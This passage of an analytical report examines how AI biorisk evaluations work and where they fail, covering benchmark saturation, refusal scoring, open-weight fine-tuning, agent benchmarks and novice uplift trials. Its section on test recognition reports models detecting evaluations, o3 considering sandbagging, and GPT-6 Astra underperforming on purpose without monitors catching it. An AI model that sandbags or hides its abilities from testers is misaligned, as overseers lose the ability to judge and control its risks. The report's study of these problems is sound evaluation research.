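More computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. In experimental planning, an agent can run a data-analysis program and fix the errors at once, but it gets no feedback on a wet-lab plan until someone does the experiment. Tests with small budgets therefore probably underestimate ability more in computational biology than in advice about bench work.

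If a model's score stays flat as its computing budget grows, the model may have reached a real limit, or the rules of the test may prevent it from using the extra computing, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. For instance, a model that has to answer in one attempt without tools can make little use of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about one test set-up unless it describes how the testers elicited that capability.

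Refusals can also lower a score, as they did on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. On another OpenAI test, which has 156 questions about why laboratory procedures went wrong, GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores are above the expert-level warning line of 36%, so refusals did not change the conclusion.

### Changes after release

A pre-release evaluation covers a model with the tools and methods that exist at the time. After release, people write new software around the model and connect it to new databases and specialised programs. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can test the model again and tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall downloaded copies. Users can also fine-tune these copies, which means training them further for a particular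 purpose.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore states that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways in which someone could feasibly modify it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a private version to be as capable as possible in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The paper assumes an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

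On one biology test with written answers, the version meant for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version scored above the expert baseline. The zero measured the model's refusals rather than its knowledge, and anyone able to remove those refusals would have had a model that behaved very differently.

Even after extra training aimed specifically at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model still did worse at this than human experts. Having it answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its scores on the two tests where OpenAI tried this. In OpenAI's own tests, the trained version beat o3 by one point on one measure and did worse on the rest. In four tests run with SecureBio, the two were about level on average. OpenAI, which had placed o3 below its High threshold, concluded that gpt-oss would also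 stay below it even after such training, and released the model.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone, but it is still a lower bound on what the model can do. It shows what OpenAI's best methods could achieve in August 2025, and the weights will remain available to people with later methods. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, even though OpenAI had not given the other models any special training. With that training, they would probably have scored higher.

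### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one such test, o3's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) included the possibility of doing badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging".

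Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best. Even these results depended on elicitation, because questions that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another.

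Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results do not show how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. Forkast reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers manipulated this awareness. In one, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. In another, researchers added statements about being tested to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers changed little or not at all. Models that mention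 being tested often behave more safely. If the awareness causes this, it would make safeguards look better than they are, which is a different problem from making a capability look weaker.

A multiple-choice biology exam is obviously a test, so testers can hardly prevent a model from recognising it. If the model then holds back, its score will understate its ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform when testers told it to, without being detected even by monitors designed to catch this. This is not evidence that the model underperforms without being told to, but it does mean that if those monitors raise no alarm, that is only weak evidence that a model tried its best.

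*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator can draw could imitate a weaker model perfectly. Trying harder to elicit the hidden ability would not expose it, although an evaluator able to draw finer distinctions might. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. At least one outside evaluator decided it could not assume this and declined to assess whether a model behaved as its developer intended, because the model seemed to recognise the tests, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

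### Advantages that testers have over attackers

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, measure the misuse risk of an existing model. A capability that no human can draw out is useless to a human attacker, so testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out capabilities. This would not be enough for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that nobody had found. Developers can give testers a "helpful-only" version, without filters or refusal training, or train a version specially for the task. Most attackers can do neither with a model that stays on the developer's servers.

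OpenAI used a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra in its tests for the Critical threshold. On three new tests of biological prediction, this version did slightly better than the standard one on two and slightly worse on the third, and it stayed below the warning line on all three. Refusals therefore probably did not cause the low scores. This strengthens the case for inability, although both versions could still have lacked the right tools or enough time.

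The testers' advantage depends on who the attacker is. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outperform amateurs, but not necessarily state programmes, whose abilities are classified. The advantage also depends on keeping the weights secure, since a thief could retrain the model as the testers did. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubt current security would stop the most capable attackers.

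Special training also depends on testers having examples of good performance to train the model on, and for a new kind of threat there may be none. Training is therefore least reliable for eliciting a model's abilities at OpenAI's Critical level, which covers new threats. The company still relies on low scores at that level.

Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out models' full abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A low score should still lower anyone's estimate of what an amateur could achieve with the same model if the testers failed after months of well-funded effort, but it should barely change that estimate if they spent only an afternoon trying simple prompts.

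### Testing the most capable version

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler argued that companies should routinely test versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, because otherwise they would underestimate the risks. Adler previously led dangerous capabilities testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare. He found that only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and that its public reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is a clear example of such a test, but OpenAI ran it on a model that anyone would soon be able to retrain.

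For a model that stays on the developer's servers, such a test may overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. The overstatement is acceptable if the aim is an upper bound, but the test takes time and computing power, and it creates a dangerous model that the developer then has to protect. A commenter on Adler's post argued that the most capable version does not yet exist on release day, because people go on building software around the model. Someone replied that this was generally true, but that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those.

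Testing a model both with and without its safeguards is a more modest step. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely did both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article on the same research, calls OpenAI's report on its o1 model the most transparent of those compared.

Companies also seldom explain how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point. The developer's safety policy lists prompting, fine-tuning and software tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but does not compare this effort with that of likely attackers. Such a comparison would have to state the attackers' assumed skills, budget and access to the model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

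## Tests run on computers: question sets and agent tasks

Much of the public evidence on AI and biological misuse comes from tests run entirely on a computer, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions or an agent uses software tools to finish a multi-step task. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined the safety documents of eight developers. Question sets that a computer can grade made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

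### How a question set works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory. Many are about why an experiment went wrong, and some include images. SecureBio built the test and describes it in an April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material, so the VCT is itself a proxy. SecureBio also tried to write questions whose answers could not be found online.

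In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with a list of statements, and the person or model must select every correct one and no incorrect one. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 0.74⁵ = 22% of the time. Someone who is right about each statement a little over 90% of the time scores 61%, and someone guessing at random scores about 3%.

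This helps explain why experts score so low. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and SecureBio's current charts use an expert baseline of 21.6%. These scores do not mean that virologists know little virology. SecureBio often gives an expert only part of a test, so comparing a model with one expert may involve far fewer than the full 322 questions.

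Models take the whole test at least ten times, and SecureBio averages the results. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the median virologist. In 2025, o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026 and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. GPT-6 Astra then scored about 58%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%.

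Once a model has outscored every expert, further gains in its score don't change its rank against them. The expert comparison therefore doesn't show the nine points that OpenAI's models gained between April and November 2026.

Small differences between scores need careful interpretation. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's result as 52.0% ± 0.3%, a margin so narrow that it probably covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the practical questions a virologist might ask, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or about 2.8 percentage points. Comparisons between models are more precise because every model answers the same questions. Even so, the last three-point gain was modest and not part of a general improvement. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse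 on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

SecureBio also wrote a second version of the VCT that is harder to solve by shortcuts, such as noticing patterns in how the answers are worded. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too. Shortcuts therefore probably explain little of its score on the original, unless the new questions are easier in other ways.

### Scores when a model refuses

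The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are refusal-corrected, meaning SecureBio leaves out the questions the model refused to answer. How refusals are counted can affect a score more than the model's knowledge does. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 10 right. It scores 7% if refusals count as wrong, 70% if they are left out, and 97% if they count as correct, as in OpenAI's cautious scoring of its tacit-knowledge test.

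A refusal-corrected score is a good estimate of what the model knows if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. But models mostly refuse questions that look dangerous, and these may well be harder or easier than average. A score from ten questions also has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

SecureBio ran into this problem with its test on human pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher corrected scores, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. These results don't show whether Claude Opus 4 knows more about the subject than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's charts show a score in a fainter colour when a model refused more than a quarter of a test, and add a warning sign when it refused more than 90%.

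It is also not always clear what counts as a refusal. When SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.5 could use specialised protein-design software, the model sometimes output a refusal and then continued with the task, in some cases finishing it. On one task, every run began with a refusal, but the model still scored above zero. Excluding those runs would discard evidence of the model's ability.

### How saturation removed the easy rule-out

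Models scored below experts on most public biology benchmarks in early 2023, but well above experts two years later. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight benchmarks. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold across these models, and o3 did twice as well as expert virologists.

Ho and Berg found that developers most often used three public benchmarks: the VCT, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). LAB-Bench, which Rodriques (2024) introduced for the research organisation FutureHouse, has 2,457 questions on skills such as reading figures and finding mistakes in procedures. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. By June 2025, only the VCT still had much room for higher scores.

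Saturation matters because developers used these tests for the reassurance a fail gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of dangerous models, meaning those able to give serious help, would pass a biology quiz, but only 5% of harmless models would. If a new model is thought to have a 20% chance of being dangerous, a fail lowers that to about 0.3%. Now suppose models improve until 95% of the harmless ones also pass. A pass then raises the probability only from 20% to just under 21%. A fail would still be reassuring, but leading models no longer fail.

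A test can still rank models after it has stopped being useful for ruling out danger. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4 described the VCT as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%. Later scores confirm their point that the test could still rank models. But a developer could no longer use it to argue that its model knew less than a virologist.

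The highest score a model could reach is below 100%, because any large question set contains some errors. Some VCT questions are also so specialised that experts barely agree on the answers. Ho and Berg thought it implausible that such problems affected half of the test, and models have since scored above 60%. As scores rise, it will become harder to tell whether an answer marked wrong is the model's mistake or a flaw in the test.

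Saturation also happens unevenly within a test. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this for the research organisation RAND with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that a question provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of getting the answer right. A question that the model gets right 98% of the time provides about 13 times less.

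Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of hard ones still does. Recent models improved most on those hard tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. An average over a whole benchmark would hide much of this gain, because the easy questions had no room for improvement.

When a test saturates, its makers usually write a harder one. If researchers run some models on both tests, they can link the two scales and keep a continuous record. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers nine companies' models over more than three years, similarly combines results into a single Bio Capabilities Index. An index like this can show how fast models are improving, but no score on it marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

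### Agents that finish a task

Question sets measure whether a model can give a correct answer, but much of an agent's practical value comes from completing work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with tasks from molecular biology. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes a program that makes a liquid-handling robot do the joining. The agent can use software tools and check its own work. A separate program, rather than a person, then grades the final design or code against fixed criteria.

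For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or similar industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. The 12 experts who tried the DNA design task had a mean score of 0.33 out of 1, and the nine who tried the robot task had a mean of 0.20. All eight models in the study beat the median expert on both tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one on the design task.

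That last result is weaker than it looks because Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the design attempts, and its perfect score covers only the rest.

The experts' low scores also reflect their programming skill as much as their knowledge of biology. Liu and colleagues corrected simple typing errors in the experts' code, but the experts still lost points for other programming mistakes. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. A biologist who joins DNA by hand every week could score badly on the robot task. The comparison therefore matters most for a threat model in which a person depends on laboratory automation and cannot program it.

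ABC-Bench is unusual because Liu and colleagues checked one of its tasks in a physical laboratory. They gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of a laboratory robot's deck and the positions of the materials. The model wrote the robot's program. A human assistant passed back any error messages but did not change the code. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the expected DNA.

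Three successes are too few to establish how often the model would succeed. By the method used earlier for tests without failures, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The model nonetheless did better with the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest that it didn't always check its work thoroughly in simulation, whereas in the laboratory somebody kept running the code until the errors stopped. The computer test therefore seems to have understated what the model could do on this task with a little help.

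ReproBAIT tests longer tasks done entirely on a computer. An agent reads scientific papers about a published biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool by itself. The score compares the rebuilt tool's performance with the original's. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, so in some cases its copy was better than the published tool.

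If the creators of a tool publish their method but withhold the trained model as a precaution, an agent that can rebuild the model makes the precaution less effective. However, rebuilding a tool from a paper is easier than inventing one, because the paper describes a method that works and gives a result to aim for. An agent can also run its code and see at once whether the result is improving, which it cannot do with living material.

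### Choosing what to do next

OpenAI's BioBasicsBench gives agents 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw wet-lab data, to test whether they can cope with the blurred images and contradictory results that real experiments produce. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, explains that older benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may remove much of the ambiguity. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that models still fall short in some areas. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can detect large differences between models but not small ones.

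After interpreting their data, researchers have to decide which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this decision. (It was made by the company Gamow Labs and is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench.) Its 20 tasks use private records from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agent receives everything the laboratory knew at a given point and has to commit to the next step. Graders then apply 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria derived from what the laboratory decided.

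Five agents tried each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, each plus or minus about seven points. The other three scored between 18% and 30%. The agents were much better at describing evidence than at acting on it. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but only 21% of those that required a choice or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

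The agents also tended to fail on the same criteria, much as several versions of the same aircraft software tended to fail together. All five agents failed on the same 182 of the 406 criteria, compared with about 59 expected if their successes were independent and all the criteria equally hard. Asking a second model would therefore help less than one would expect from the separate scores.

Reilly and colleagues then chose five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. Each hint pointed to evidence already in the records, or to how to weigh it, without giving the answer. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra made all five decisions correctly. Its total score rose from 20% to 75% on one task, but only from 35% to 40% on another. The researchers tried each hint only once and did not repeat the tasks without hints, so luck may account for some of the change,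 but it is unlikely to explain all five successes.

The result suggests that a user who knows where to look can get far more from a model than one who does not. This fits the expectation that people with some training benefit more than complete beginners. It also means a low score rules out less, since an expert user could supply the missing sentence without noticing.

The 41% does not estimate how often an agent would make a good decision in an ordinary laboratory, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model solved too easily, making the final set harder than a typical week's decisions. Another laboratory with the same records might also have made a different but equally sensible choice. Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, so it benefits commercially from showing that agents still fall short.

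Other evidence also points to a weakness in open-ended thinking. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new threats when given minimal prompts. Turner quotes them as saying that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways. Two people's judgement of one model is weak evidence, and OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous.

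Developers are building more tests of this sort. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents have to judge whether a pattern in the data reflects biology or noise, and whether the data can answer the question. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, offers 750 tasks written by experts. They argue that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions about knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. These tests are more realistic than the old quizzes, but it is harder to say what a score means for safety. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet have a threshold for what would count as concerning uplift in the simulated laboratory that Sequitur Research ran.

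### Whether the tests measure the real obstacles

A high score matters for risk only if the test measures something that would otherwise have stopped an attacker. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research available at the time and doubted that the tests did. They found the studies immature and often speculative. Most examined access to information, an early stage of any attack, and none connected it to the later stages, which require materials, equipment and practical skill. Some comparisons were also poor. One early study had no control group using only the internet, so it could not show that the models added anything.

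Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now out of date, since it concerned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and they said it might not hold for later ones. Their criticisms of method remain more relevant. They asked for clearer comparisons, more attention to models built for biology, and analysis of the whole chain of steps from an idea to harm. ABC-Bench partly meets the first request by describing in detail who the experts were and what they could use. Liu and Nedungadi's team also recommend that tasks correspond to steps along such a chain, but their benchmark covers only a few of those steps.

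Ho and Berg studied the tests that developers were using in mid-2025. They had similar doubts but reached a more worried conclusion. They thought the VCT much more informative than the other public benchmarks because it tests practical know-how. In one part of LAB-Bench, by contrast, models have to find mistakes that the benchmark's makers inserted into published procedures. Artificial mistakes may not resemble real ones, and anyone using the procedure could look up the correct version.

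Written tests do not directly measure the physical skills that people need in a laboratory and learn by doing the work. They also do not measure whether someone could get access to a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but thought that sceptics might overstate them. Virology experts do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to laboratories.

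How much this matters depends on how knowledge and physical ability combine. Suppose a novice needs both, and has a 1% chance of managing the physical work. If a model raises the chance of getting the knowledge right from 20% to 90%, the overall chance of success rises from 0.2% to 0.9%, which is more than fourfold but less than one percentage point. But the people who can do the physical work are mostly trained biologists, many of whom already have the knowledge, so the gain among those most likely to succeed could be much smaller. The model might also help with the physical work, for example by analyzing photographs of a failed experiment, which would change the 1% too. Evaluators cannot determine from a question set which of these descriptions is closest to the truth.

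Ho and Berg also complained that, outside the public benchmarks, developers often said too little about their tests for readers to interpret the results. In one test of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people with planning, the level of concern was a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25%, which would be 125%, but Anthropic did not explain whether scores could go above 100%. Protecting dangerous information can justify some secrecy, but hardly the omission of the scale. Four of the eight companies had published nothing to show whether they tested for biological risk.

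Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was largely right to add its extra protections. They did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they found that the tests could no longer rule this out, which they accepted as a reason for caution.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine how far benchmark scores are from an estimate of real-world risk, and what work remains to connect them. SecureBio, which makes such tests, called the relationship between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question in its review of 2025 and made it a priority for 2026. Blunt safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in the manuscript, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the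 checking by hand.

### The case for cheap and repeatable tests

The fullest defence of these tests accepts most of the criticism. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the kinds of evidence about AI and biological risk from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from past attempts or from interviews with experts
2. tests run on computers
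3. trials that measure whether people do better in a real laboratory with AI
4. actual incidents and near misses

The ranking has no separate place for demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a chatbot. They can prove that a model can do something once, but SecureBio regards them mainly as a way to communicate stronger evidence. Even an actual incident might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without AI. This would be especially hard to prove if the first attackers were people who were almost capable already, as SecureBio expects.

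The argument for the second level is mostly about cost and speed. Building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, while developers release new models every few months. SecureBio compares benchmarks to laboratory studies in drug development, which are less convincing than trials in patients but guide most of the decisions made before those trials. On this view, dismissing computer tests completely means requiring better evidence than anyone could produce in time.

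SecureBio lists several ways the tests can understate or overstate a model's ability. Weak elicitation understates it, but if test questions leak into the training data, the model can memorise the answers and look more capable than it is. Test makers can keep their questions private to prevent this. Developers also have a growing incentive to influence the results, since a high score can now oblige them to add safeguards. SecureBio suggests that a company could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test while its underlying ability continued to grow.

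AI systems can also improve gradually on a benchmark but suddenly become useful in practice. Coding agents improved gradually on tests, then quickly became good enough for much real work. SecureBio doubts that anyone could say in advance what level of test performance would mark a similar change in biology.

The remaining benefit SecureBio claims is that a low score can rule out a danger, provided that testers have made a proper effort to elicit the model's abilities. This reasoning is sound, but it applies to fewer tests than it once did. The VCT can no longer rule out help with the knowledge it covers. Models still score low on tests of judgement and invention, but the one-sentence hints in LabBench show how quickly some of those scores can rise. SecureBio warns that wrongly ruling out a danger would be far worse than a false alarm, so a developer should demand more evidence before relying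 on a low score than before responding to a high one.

SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it is defending its own work here, but its most useful proposal would test whether benchmarks deserve trust. Vaccine researchers often measure antibodies in the blood instead of waiting to see who falls ill, because earlier trials showed that antibody levels predict protection. SecureBio wants to find similar "correlates of uplift", which are benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. A few expensive laboratory trials could then show how to interpret the results of many cheaper benchmarks.

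Comparing whole trials with whole benchmarks would take a long time. With only five trials, the correlation between benchmark scores and uplift would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. SecureBio suggests using the details of each trial instead. If a model's bad advice caused a participant to fail at a certain step, researchers can write a benchmark question about that step and see whether newer models get it right. One trial could supply dozens of such questions.

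In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial in which models had often given novices wrong advice. They found that models from 2026 were more accurate. Even with better advice, those novices might not have succeeded, because they would still have had to recognise it, follow it and do the physical work correctly.

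## Trials with people

Trials with people measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the model caused it.

From June to August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public wet-lab trial of this kind to date, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later re-examined it. Novices who used AI models were no more likely to finish the main work than novices who had only the internet, even though the models included o3, which had outscored nearly all virologists on the VCT.

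### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. One group of 76 could use the internet, but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants worked alone on five tasks. Three "core" tasks used low-risk materials to represent the main stages of making a virus in a laboratory.

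Participants received goals but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Most of these novices were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were closer to Anthropic's "people with basic STEM backgrounds" than to the general public.

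In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. If the models made no difference, chance alone would give the model group a result at least this good about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

On individual tasks the model group usually did slightly better, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial:

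| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the product | 7% | 10% |

The largest gap was in growing cells, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way, and the chance that at least one of four independent tests would produce a P value this low by chance is about 10%.

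The model group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps within a task follow one another, and a person who gets halfway through a task adds to the count at every step up to that point. After allowing for this, Hong and colleagues put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

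The people who finished the core work seem to have been unusually capable. In the internet group, 12% succeeded at production, which was open only to people who had already grown cells, and 18% succeeded at assembling DNA. If the two successes were independent, about 2% of the group would have done both, but 6.6% did.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

Only nine people finished the core work. If two more people in the model group had finished it, that group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

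The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. With about 75 people per group, this would have given them 90% power. The real success rates were much lower, and a difference between two small percentages is harder to detect. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

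n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of a false alarm and of a missed effect the researchers accept. With the usual choices (a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power), (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% then takes about 320 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had. The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and needs about 250.

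Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance of detecting a tripling was 73%.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that the AI models raised the success rate on a typical task of this sort 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that the AI models helped at all. For the core work the estimate is 1.3-fold, and the top of its interval, 2.35, would mean a success rate of about 15%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The results make a very large effect unlikely but are quite consistent with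 a modest benefit.

A smaller trial looks more alarming. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the internet succeeded, compared with three of the five who also had OpenAI's o1. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The paper is inconsistent about the second attempts, as it reports one further success in the internet group but gives that group's total as three.

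Romero-Severson and colleagues don't think uplift studies should aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck, and divide the work so that someone who fails one part can still try the next. Such a division would have helped in Active Site's trial, where people who failed to grow cells never reached production. But a developer cannot tell from notes on ten people whether its model doubles the success rate, and capability thresholds depend on that kind of result.

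### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gain much more from models when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is about as high as the upper end of Active Site's.

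The multiple looks less dramatic beside the scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, gives them as about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. The ratio of these rounded figures is closer to 3.4, so the published multiple presumably includes some statistical adjustment.

The novices still beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, because these tests are very hard even for experts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

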